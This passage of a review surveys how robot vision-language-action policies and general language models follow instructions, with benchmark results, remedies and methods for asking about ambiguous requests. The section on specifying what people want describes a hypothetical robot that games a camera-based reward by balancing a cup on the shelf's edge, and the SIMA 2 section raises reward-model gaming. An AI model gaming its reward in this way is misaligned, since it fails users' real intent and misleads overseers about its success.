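Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on these suites with the instructions hidden. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, took normally trained models and removed the instructions only at test time.

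| LIBERO suite | VLA trained with instructions | Same VLA trained without them | π0.5, normal test | π0.5, instruction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 98.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 92.4% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

Without instructions, both models succeeded about one time in ten on LIBERO-Goal, as the entropy argument predicts for ten tasks in one scene. On the other suites, a VLA could score around 90% or more without ever receiving an instruction. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, averaged only 18.5% when the instruction was blank. A blank instruction is an unfamiliar input that may disrupt the policy, so the low score doesn't prove that π0 understood the words.

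The problem also appears outside LIBERO. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, Lian and colleagues' model averaged 47.8% with instructions and 44.7% without. On two large sets of real robot recordings, the training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. The researchers call these losses comparable, but the second is over 60% higher, so the instructions probably carried some information there.

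### Nonsense instructions and new tasks

The standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) makes larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Models that scored over 90% on the standard test fell as low as 0%, and their scores dropped most when the positions or the task changed. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4. The arm often reached for where the object had been in training. The tasks can be done, since a general model that operated the robot through tools succeeded most of the time.

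In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before. It also picked up a can of soup that stood in the bottle's place, and closed its gripper on air when the spot was empty. Success after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence of understanding, though one example can't show how common this behaviour is.

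LIBERO-Plus, another extension of the benchmark, found larger effects. According to Watts and Cui, changing the instruction lowered the scores of the ten VLAs it tested by between 14 and 50 percentage points. LIBERO-Plus also concluded that much of the models' apparent robustness came from ignoring the instruction.

A more direct test is to give the agent a different instruction in a familiar scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* does this with LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 new instructions for LIBERO scenes. When given these instructions, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and instead completed the task it had trained on in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Some of the new tasks were harder or involved unfamiliar objects. This may partly explain the low success rates, but it can't explain why the robots so often carried out the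 old task.

In one group of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task required and kept the instructions the same. Average success across three VLAs rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do many of these tasks, but had been reaching for the familiar object instead.

### When one word matters too much

VLAs can also be too sensitive to wording. π0.5's trouble with "hot plate" is one example. Watts and Cui found that replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered the success rate by 56 percentage points for π0.5 and 19 for π0. π0 put an eggplant on a sponge in 69% of attempts when the request used the words "purple eggplant", but in only 8% when it used "eggplant" alone. On another task, adding "purple" lowered the success rate by 30 points. Just changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

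To find such cases, they had a language model propose instructions that differed by one edit, then ran each instruction 50 times on π0.5 or 72 times on π0. They kept cases where the difference was statistically significant at p < 0.05, and for π0.5 they also required a gap of at least 18 points. They discarded 8 of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because the less successful phrase could have referred to more than one object in the scene. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce on average about 21 significant differences among the 426 pairs of instructions for π0.5. A difference between 100% and 2% over 50 attempts each is far too large to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences may be.

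On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, 44% of the pairs differed significantly by at least 18 points. On other tasks, only 5% did, about what chance would produce. Similarly, deliberately convoluted requests cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuned tasks but made no measurable difference on the others (52% with the standard wording, 48% with the convoluted one). Watts and Cui suggest that the policy attends to language only where training has taught it to.

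They also estimated how much of π0's difficulty with unfamiliar tasks came from the phrasing. For each of 12 tasks, a vision-language model (VLM) wrote 16 versions of the instruction and the robot tried them all. The VLM then used the scores to write 16 more, for a total of three rounds. With the standard wording, π0 did 21 points better on tasks whose nouns all appeared in its training instructions than on tasks with an unfamiliar noun. With the best wording for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. The gains were the same on table layouts that the search had not used, so they can't be explained by picking wordings that scored well by chance.

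This result extends only partly to π0.5, which succeeded 99% of the time on its fine-tuned tasks and 66% on the others, even with the best phrases. Finding the best phrase also took many attempts at the same task, which a person giving a robot a new request can't make in advance.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy trained from scratch. Both learned 28 simulated tasks, some with one arm and some with two. Rewording the instruction lowered ACT's score by less than 1 point, and removing it or replacing it with random words made almost no difference either. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores its instructions. It still did better than π0.5 on the unchanged tasks, averaging 29.2% against 21.2% with one arm and 44.5% against 12.6% with two.

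Rewording the instructions lowered π0.5's success rate by an average of 19.2 percentage points on the one-armed tasks and 24.0 on the two-armed ones, counting only tasks with at least 10% success under the original wording. In relative terms, success across all the two-armed tasks fell by 63.6% with a reworded instruction, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with an instruction for another task and 91.2% with random words. An agent that follows an instruction for another task should score lower, because only the original task counts towards the score.

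### How both problems can be true

*One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) offers two terms that help to distinguish policies that ignore words from policies that fail because of a single word. Decision invariance means keeping the correct action when the wording changes but the task doesn't. Decision sensitivity means changing the action correctly when the task changes. All four language models tested were better at invariance than sensitivity. These models chose from lists of robot actions and did not control a robot, but the distinction applies to VLAs too.

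| What the policy has learned | Same task, new wording | Practised task, standard wording, shared scene | New task in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| To act on the scene alone | Succeeds if the scene reveals the task | Can only guess | Does the old task |
| To tell the training sentences apart | May fail | Succeeds | Usually fails |
| What the words refer to | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if it has the motor skill |

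The same model can fit either of the first two rows, depending on the scene. When a scene has only one task, π0.5 has little need for the instruction. When ten tasks share a scene, it must tell ten sentences apart, but it can do so without learning what each word means. If "stove" is enough to identify a sentence, the policy may depend on that exact word and be unable to identify the task when the request says "hot plate" instead.

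In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) confirmed that π0.5 uses instructions when tasks share a scene. They tested a version with an added text encoder on reworded LIBERO-Goal tasks. It succeeded 75.6% of the time with the right instruction and 2.9% of the time when the main language input received an instruction for another task.

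### Scenes with many possible tasks

To make the words indispensable throughout training, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, built scenes that each allow several tasks. Four of the scene set-ups allow 16 tasks, one allows 7 and one allows 4, which makes 75 tasks. With equal numbers of demonstrations, the average uncertainty about the task is:

H(task|scene) = (64 × log₂ 16 + 7 × log₂ 7 + 4 × log₂ 4) / 75 = 3.78 bits

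The average for the 40 usual LIBERO tasks is 0.88 bits. LIBERO-Goal supplies nearly all of it, since a quarter of 3.32 is 0.83.

After training, the researchers swapped the positions of objects, combined familiar words in new ways, or did both. They used only simple objects and movements that the robot had practised, and scored intent and execution separately. The robot gets credit for intent if it tries for the right object, place or movement, even if it then drops the object. The table shows π0.5's scores, averaged over spatial relations, object properties, movement constraints and simple logic.

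| What changed in the test | Intent score with the instruction | Intent score with a blank instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.1% | 14.9% |
| Positions of the objects | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| Combination of words | 38.5% | 14.3% |
| Both | 36.1% | 12.0% |

The first row shows that π0.5 relied heavily on the instruction, as it had to in these scenes, but the other rows show how little it had learned about what the instruction meant. Training scenes with several tasks prevent a policy from inferring the task from the scene. However, if each object stands in roughly the same place throughout training, the policy can still treat a sentence as a code for a movement to that place, without having to find the object. π0's results on spatial relations fit this explanation especially well, since its intent score fell from 98.2% to 0.0% when the objects swapped places.

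All nine policies in the study got worse when the layout or the wording changed. Training π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 25 raised its scores on object properties, but the gap between its scores on familiar instructions and on new combinations stayed at about 55 points. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts in training would help. In a small trial with a real robot, π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones, although the two sets of tasks were not matched for difficulty.

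### Where the meaning gets lost

A policy could fail because its VLM misunderstands the instruction or because its action generator makes poor use of what the VLM provides. Yin and Zhang looked for the cause with LIBERO-Para, a set of 4,092 trials that reword the instructions for LIBERO-Goal tasks without changing the tasks. Success rates fell from 98.2% to 46.8% for VLA-Adapter, from 72.0% to 4.5% for SmolVLA, and from 93.0% to 73.6% for π0.5, which is much larger than the other two.

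They first held the image fixed and compared the action each model produced for a reworded instruction with its actions for the ten standard instructions. The closest standard action belonged to the correct task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter, 51.6% for SmolVLA and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% for guessing. Even SmolVLA, which almost never completed a reworded task, had therefore kept some information about the task.

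They then intervened in VLA-Adapter, whose separate action module receives the output of its language backbone. In runs with a reworded instruction, they replaced the language features entering the module's last block with those from the standard instruction. The success rate rose from 60% to 96%. By itself, this shows only that the action module works when it receives familiar input.

A second intervention gives better evidence that the backbone preserves the meaning of a reworded instruction. Using eight of the ten tasks, Yin and Zhang identified 32 directions in which the features shift when the wording changes. They removed these directions from the features for the other two tasks, without supplying the standard wording, and success over 20 trials rose from 55% to 90%. The features for the reworded instructions must therefore have contained the task, mixed with a shift that the action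 module couldn't handle.

This diagnosis is well supported only for VLA-Adapter. Replacing features in its last block removed 96.8% of the difference between its actions for the reworded and standard instructions. The best single replacement removed only 10.5% in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5, so the problem in those models is not confined to one place.

*RoboFollow* found problems in both parts. It tested VLMs with its own set of 20 questions about the objects in a scene, their colours and their positions. PaliGemma, the VLM from which π0.5 was built, answered one correctly, and the version inside the fine-tuned robot policy answered three. A newer VLM, Qwen3-VL, answered 19, but the performance of a policy built on it still collapsed when the layout or the wording changed, which suggests that the action module couldn't use the VLM's understanding of the scene. PaliGemma's low scores may also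 depend on the questions, since other researchers found that it understood similar robot scenes fairly well.

### What the remedies achieve

The most common remedy is paraphrase augmentation, which trains the policy on several wordings of each instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write these wordings. The table shows its result alongside those of other remedies, but the tests differ, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

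| Remedy | Model | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases in training | π0 | Reworded LIBERO tasks | 45.1% | 66.8% |
| Paraphrases in training | π0.5 | Reworded LIBERO tasks | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Rules for rewriting requests | π0 | Requests in people's own words | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Rules for rewriting requests | π0.5 | Reworded tasks from its fine-tuning data | 93.6% | 97.8% |
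| Separate text encoder | VLA-Adapter | LIBERO-Para | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| Separate text encoder | π0.5 | LIBERO-Para | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| LangForce | VLA built on Qwen3-VL | SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Guidance from a vision-only model | π0.5 | New tasks in LIBERO scenes | 13.2% | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions helps a model that has seen little varied language, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 with and without paraphrases and tested both versions in SimplerEnv, which simulates real robot set-ups. Watts and Cui used the version fine-tuned with paraphrases in their own tests.

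| Change to the instruction | π0 | π0 trained with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| A less common verb | 47.6% → 38.5% | 56.6% → 45.1% |
| Object described by its appearance | 59.8% → 43.1% | 70.5% → 41.3% |
| A negation about another object | 46.5% → 22.2% | 55.2% → 33.0% |

The model trained with paraphrases did better on the original instructions, but still lost between 11.5 and 29.2 points. When the instruction used a less common verb, the model's gripper still reached the right object in 98.6% of attempts, as often as before, but the model completed fewer tasks. Reaching the right object is weak evidence of understanding in these scenes, because many contain only the objects the task needs. In scenes with distracting objects and requests that needed common sense, such as one for "rabbit's favorite vegetables", the ordinary fine-tuned π0 reached the right object only 38.9% of the time.

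Watts and Cui left the policy unchanged and rewrote the request before the robot moved. For π0, they gave a language model thousands of scored phrasings and had it write 10 to 20 rules, such as using "plate" instead of "dish". They scored phrasings by success rate on tasks they could simulate, and on the rest by how closely the policy's gripper commands matched an expert's. On requests from a survey of 37 people, the rules raised π0's success rate from 23% to about 28%, while a single generic rule raised it to about 25%. Most of π0.5's gain came from a few substitutions. Replacing "hot plate" or "burner" with "stove", for example, added 45 points on about 9 of the 200 test phrases. The rules made no difference to π0.5 on tasks outside its fine-tuning data. All the tests were in simulation.

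The separate text encoder follows from Yin and Zhang's diagnosis. It processes the sentence without the image, so the action module receives a more stable signal, which the policy later combines with the scene. Adding the encoder to VLA-Adapter while keeping the original language input raised success only to 47.3%, because the policy kept relying on the original input. The full method replaces that input with the fixed sentence "perform the task". All of these tests used new wordings of ten familiar tasks, so they don't show whether the encoder would help with new tasks.

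LangForce changes the training objective. In principle, it rewards an action for revealing which instruction the robot received:

log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v)

Suppose a scene allows ten equally likely tasks, so p(ℓ|v) is 0.1. An action that fits only the instructed task makes p(ℓ|a,v) equal to 1 and earns log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If the scene already determines the instruction, p(ℓ|v) is 1 and no action can earn a positive reward, so the method needs training scenes that allow more than one instruction.

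The gain in SimplerEnv is hard to interpret because the scenes contain so few objects. A real-robot test is more informative because its scene contained four vegetables. LangForce raised successes in that test from 71 to 97 out of 120. LangForce didn't help in *RoboFollow*'s scene on object properties. When familiar words appeared in new combinations, the intent score was 18.6% with LangForce and 31.1% for the same kind of model without it.

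Guidance adjusts the robot's actions while it is running. As in SIMA, the system predicts an action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, this reduced how often π0.5 did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, with a separately trained model supplying the prediction without words. *RoboFollow* tested a simpler version that got this prediction by blanking out the instruction. Even at the weaker of two settings, it lowered π0.5's intent score on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 55.9%. *RoboFollow* attributes the drop to the prediction without words, which is steady when a scene suggests one task but becomes a guess among many when it suggests sixteen, so that exaggerating the difference mostly adds noise.

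Zhan and colleagues also use guidance, and they count success with a blank instruction as a sign of robustness. π0's success rate with blank instructions rose from 25.2% to 69.7% when they combined guidance with paraphrases. This result could equally count against the method, because a robot that completes a task nobody requested is not following instructions.

Lian and colleagues regard collecting demonstrations of several tasks in each scene as the more fundamental solution, though an expensive one. *RoboFollow* shows that such scenes make a policy use its instructions, but that 16 tasks in a fixed layout don't teach it what the words mean. Hill and colleagues' agent became better at applying "not" to new objects as its training covered more objects, which suggests that much greater variety could help here too. The developers of π0.7, a newer model that *RoboFollow* did not test, report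 that it follows instructions better after training on more diverse data.

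## What changes when a general language model is itself the agent?

When SayCan or Voyager plans in words, something else, such as a learned skill or a ready-made command, carries out the movements. In a robot-use agent, the language model chooses every movement itself.

Tang and colleagues' agent works in rounds of looking, reasoning and moving. The model ends each round's reasoning with an action such as this:

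```
{"arm": {"x": 4, "y": -2, "z": -10, "roll": 0, "pitch": 0, "yaw": 0},
 "gripper": {"width": 0}}
```

If x points forward, y to the left and z up, this moves the gripper 4 cm forward, 2 cm to the right and 10 cm down. The instruction and all earlier rounds stay in the input, so the model can detect that the red cup didn't rise with the gripper and try a different grasp. To use another robot, the researchers change the description in the prompt.

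### A language model trained in BabyAI

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea that replaced the images of the BabyAI grid world with text. At each step, the agent receives its goal, a description of what is in view and a list of six actions, such as "turn left" and "pick up".

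The policy is Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. It doesn't write any reasoning. As SayCan did with its skills, it scores each action by how probable the words are:

p(action | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) × p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × …

If the language model gives "go" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "forward" a probability of 0.8, "go forward" scores 0.4, the product of the two. Rescaling the six actions' scores to add up to 1 gives the policy. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded actions more probable.

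The agent reached 80% success after 250,000 steps. A version that kept only the pre-trained word vectors was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. A smaller model, with 80 million parameters, also learned much less well.

Giving objects invented names such as "faze dax" lowered the agent's success rate by only 13%, but replacing every action with a synonym, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", lowered it by 87%. With everything in French, the agent reached a named object 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random actions.

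Carta and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation. When the task was to go to a named object, the language model trained on reward succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the same model trained to imitate a program that never failed. The margin of error was about 7 points, so this is modest evidence in favour of learning from reward.

### Learning from groups of attempts

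Tang and colleagues used no demonstrations to train Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters and publicly available weights. Each episode lasts about 20 rounds and contains about 94,000 tokens, but the model receives only one reward for it, either 1 or 0.

To judge an episode, the algorithm compares it with other attempts at the same task from the same starting position. Each group has eight episodes, and the advantage of episode i is:

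Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of the eight episodes succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes all reasoning and action tokens from the successful episodes more probable and those from the failed episodes less probable. If only one episode succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, so rarer successes get more weight.

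This way of assigning credit is crude because a clumsy move in a successful episode gets the same +1.73 as the grasp that made the episode succeed. *CaPtain* (2026) describes a finer method for a smaller model that controls robots by writing code. A critic with access to the simulator's hidden state credits each request the model makes according to how much that request changed the predicted chance of success.

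If all eight episodes fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. Groups with no successes were a serious problem at the start, when the model succeeded about 2% of the time on three of the four LIBERO suites and 0.4% of the time on the fourth, LIBERO-Long. If every attempt had the same chance of success, only 15% of groups (1 − 0.98⁸) would contain a success on the first three suites, and only 3% on LIBERO-Long.

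Tang and colleagues therefore left LIBERO-Long out at first. After 148 training steps on the other suites, the model succeeded on 39.0% of LIBERO-Long episodes without having trained on that suite. At that rate, about 98% of groups would contain both successes and failures. They then added LIBERO-Long to the training, and the model's success rate on it rose to 53.2%. The last stage used two tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. The whole process took about 50,000 hours of computing on data-centre chips.

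### Old tasks, new tasks and a real robot

Training on LIBERO raised the model's average success rate there from 1.6% to 74.4%. The table compares this model with π0.5, which learned the same tasks from demonstrations. The last four rows come from LIBERO-PRO, the altered version of the benchmark.

| Test | Tang and colleagues' model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 74.4% | 96.9% |
| Reworded instruction | 73.3% | 95.8% |
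| Objects with a different appearance | 60.2% | 96.0% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |

π0.5 is clearly better whenever the movement it learned is still the right one, which includes the original tasks and mere rewording. The reasoning model is far better when the robot has to do something else. A factory that repeats ten fixed tasks would prefer π0.5, while a household robot would often face the last two rows. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 figures from other papers, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to come from small differences in procedure.

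They then tested the model on a real two-armed robot that had not appeared in its training. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, and the original Qwen model in none. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. The tasks were lifting an object and lining up three blocks, the same two the model had been trained on in RoboDojo, so only the robot and the physical setting were new. A version trained only on LIBERO, which included neither task, succeeded in 7 trials.

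Transfer to other tasks was uneven. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks the final model had not practised, the success rate rose from 5.4% to 37.3%. But on the full RoboDojo benchmark, the model succeeded in only 21 of 540 episodes, 15 of them on the two practised tasks. In 370 episodes, it failed because it ran out of room for text and images before finishing.

### Reasoning, model size or training?

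The Qwen model has a setting for how long it reasons. Tang and colleagues trained it only at the highest setting. For the version trained on LIBERO, they also ran tests at the lowest setting.

| Effort when tested | Tokens of reasoning per move | Time per move | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 860 | 1.1 seconds | 21.9% |
| Highest | 3,230 | 4.3 seconds | 74.4% |

At 4.3 seconds per move on a fast data-centre chip, a 20-move task takes nearly a minute and a half of reasoning. At the speeds the researchers measured on other hardware, the longer reasoning would take about 15 seconds per move on a consumer graphics card and about a minute per move on a laptop. They measured the speeds with compressed weights, which make the model less accurate, but measured the success rates with full weights, so they have not shown 74.4% success at 4.3 seconds per move.

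The trained model relies on long reasoning, but this doesn't prove that the task requires it. The model had always practised at the highest effort setting, so low effort was unfamiliar. If it had practised with short reasoning, it might have learned to manage with less. Long reasoning was also not enough by itself, since the original model succeeded only 1.6% of the time at the highest setting.

The missing comparison is a run with the same Qwen model, tasks and reward, but no written reasoning during training. If that model also followed new instructions in familiar scenes, the reasoning could not be the main cause. Training the same model on demonstrations in a second run would show how much depends on learning by trial and error. π0.5 can't replace either run, because it differs from the Qwen model in size, pre-training, training signal and the form of its actions, as well as in reasoning.

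Tang and colleagues trained only one size of model, so their experiment can't measure the effect of scale. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) gives more direct evidence about scale because it compares open-weight models of different generations, families and sizes. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) reports that further training made a 9-billion-parameter planner better at both choosing a VLA's skills and writing control code. So this kind of training can help smaller models too, at least when other software handles the movements.

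The before-and-after comparison on LIBERO is good evidence that reinforcement learning produced the gain in success. The reason the result carries over to new tasks is less certain. Tang and colleagues suggest that the original model could already interpret an instruction and a scene, and that training taught it to act on that interpretation. This is consistent with the model's average score on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision, which fell by only 0.15 points, so the model seems to have kept its original abilities.

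### Frontier models on robots

Some of the strongest general models can operate a robot even when the people testing them have given them no such training. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 attempts at each. It averaged a 22.5% success rate, beating all 40 robot policies on the benchmark's public ranking. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, reached 0.9% through the same interface.

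| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended, or specified by words or images | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra's lead came from tasks where the main difficulty is working out what to do. It arranged blocks into the largest possible number 60% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the best robot policy on that task. But it built a tower only 2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the best policy. The comparison somewhat favoured Astra, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the robot policies did not.

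*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave Astra much more help. Before the test, the model studied the benchmark's training demonstrations and wrote itself notes and programs. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. With this help it succeeded on 81.9% of RoboDojo episodes, but an episode took more than three hours on average. The notes helped less as tasks moved further from the demonstrations. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one demonstration had lowered Astra's success rate from 22.9% to 17.9%, perhaps because the model copied positions from a scene with a different layout.

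*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also tested Astra combined with π0.5. On RoboDojo, Astra alone succeeded 15.6% of the time and π0.5 alone 6.9%. When Astra set subgoals and π0.5 tried to carry them out unchecked, the rate was 5.8%, so good subgoals did not help a controller that couldn't achieve them. When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements four at a time and could change them, the rate rose to 25.8%.

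Real robots were harder for Astra to control. Across eight of them, it picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. On a humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single manipulation trial took over an hour. Zhang and colleagues stopped their own tests on real robots after Astra's commands damaged the equipment.

In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine frontier models on the same real two-armed robot. Each model had 40 actions per trial and earned partial credit for unfinished tasks. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

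Much of the difference between models lay in how they checked their work. A bowl's rim is so thin that the sensor gives almost the same reading whether the gripper is holding the rim or nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper slightly to check whether they had the bowl, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they had already grasped and tried again.

More reasoning helped Opus 5.5, which scored 38.2% at high effort and 48.3% at extra-high effort. It did not clearly help GPT-6 Astra, which scored best at high effort. Astra also scored the trials from video. Its own score was not the highest, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but judging errors could affect every result.

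From July to October 2026, the record score doubled about every 54 days. This trend is based on few models, and the score can double only once more because it is capped at 100%. Speed and cost improved too. The fastest set-up, with Astra, completed a subtask every 1.1 minutes at a cost of $4.51, while the cheapest, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, took 4.2 minutes and cost $0.38.

Researchers disagree about how large a role general models will play in robotics. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, interviewed in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot would need a smaller model as an onboard backup in case its internet connection failed.

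### An agent that practises on its own

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* uses a general model to control a video game character. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini Flash-Lite model completed only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%. In 2025 the SIMA team concluded that the ability to act doesn't emerge from pre-training on text and images. Astra's results with robots make that less certain, although its training for computer use may have helped.

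SIMA 2 is a Gemini Flash-Lite model trained first on a mix of recordings of people playing video games and ordinary Gemini training data, and then with reinforcement learning. It writes its keyboard and mouse commands as text and can reason before it acts. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that this meant the red one.

SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA. It could also follow requests in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay training was in English. The multilingual results are examples without success rates, but they contrast with those of Carta and colleagues' agent, which failed in French.

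SIMA 2 lost some general ability during training. It scored 15% lower than the original model on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The team calls such losses minor. Tang and colleagues found no measurable loss in their own model. They used only reinforcement learning, which may preserve existing knowledge better than imitation does, but the two projects also differ in their models and tasks.

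SIMA 2 then practised without human demonstrations in ASKA, a Viking survival game that had not been part of its training. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it at first passed fewer than a quarter, where a pass was a score of 50 or more. It eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players.

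These scores came from the same reward model that guided the training, so some of the rise could reflect behaviour that Gemini rates more highly but that is no better. A separate test gives better evidence of learning, because when people told the agent what to do next, it built a shelter within an hour, which the original SIMA 2 could not do.

The team repeated the process in Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. After practising in city scenes, SIMA 2 scored higher on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Gemini again produced the scores.

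Gemini's scoring rules reward the agent for avoiding unnecessary actions as well as for finishing the task, so an agent told to "Gather the berries" can lose points for wandering on the way, even though the instruction doesn't forbid it.

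## How well do words specify what a person wants?

A robot told to "put the red cup on the shelf" can disappoint the speaker in three ways:

- The request has several readings. Two red cups are on the table, and the robot moves the wrong one.
- The robot misreads a clear request. There is only one red cup, but the robot puts the red plate on the shelf.
- The robot understands the request and pursues something else. It can correctly answer which cup the speaker means. But its training rewarded it whenever a camera showed a cup on the shelf, so it balances the cup on the very edge, in full view of the camera.

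Asking the speaker can settle the first case. In the second, rewording the instruction may help, since robot policies are often sensitive to single words. In the third, the instruction was already clear and the robot understood it, so rewording it changes little.

### Requests with several readings

*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls an instruction ambiguous if an agent would have to make a risky guess or ask a question to carry it out. The same instruction can therefore be ambiguous in one room and clear in another.

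| Kind | Cause | Household example | Share of ambiguous instructions in their benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Several objects fit the noun | "Pick up the cup", with two cups on the table | 46.0% |
| Attribute | A subjective or relative word fits several objects | "Pick up the nice cup" | 19.1% |
| Spatial | The direction depends on the viewpoint | "Pick up the cup to the left of the plate" | 15.1% |
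| Action | The object is clear but the verb is not | "Deal with the cup" | 19.8% |

The shares reflect how the researchers built the benchmark, not how people usually talk. The benchmark also includes only instructions that all three annotators classified the same way, which removes borderline cases. Existing models still did badly. One recognised 93% of the clear instructions but only 9% of the instance ambiguities, because it labelled nearly everything clear. Another caught 90% of the instance ambiguities but accepted only 21% of the clear instructions. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data brought these models' overall scores to between 77% and 83%.

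### Deciding when to ask

A robot that asks about everything saves nobody much work. KnowNo, a system by Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tries to ask only when it needs to. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. Language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take these probabilities at face value. It uses a method called conformal prediction to set a threshold:

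1. Collect N example scenarios and label the right option in each. The score of a scenario is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, ε. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
3. In a new situation, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.
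4. If the set contains exactly one option, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

Suppose there are nine example scenarios and ε is 0.2. The model gave the right options probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. Each option's score is 1 minus its probability. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is set by the eighth-smallest score, which is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.35. If someone says "put the cup on the shelf" and the model gives the red cup 0.48 and the blue cup 0.40, both exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which one. If the request is "put the red cup on the shelf" and the red cup gets 0.90, no other option can reach 0.35, so the robot acts.

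With this procedure, the prediction set contains the right option at least 80% of the time, on average over possible sets of examples. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model produces larger sets and therefore more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of scenarios that triggered a question rose from 67% to 86%.

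The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the examples, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. Tests in a real kitchen included requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal. The robot completed 76% of tasks with KnowNo and 51% without help. Its plans were right more often, but it failed to carry some of them out.

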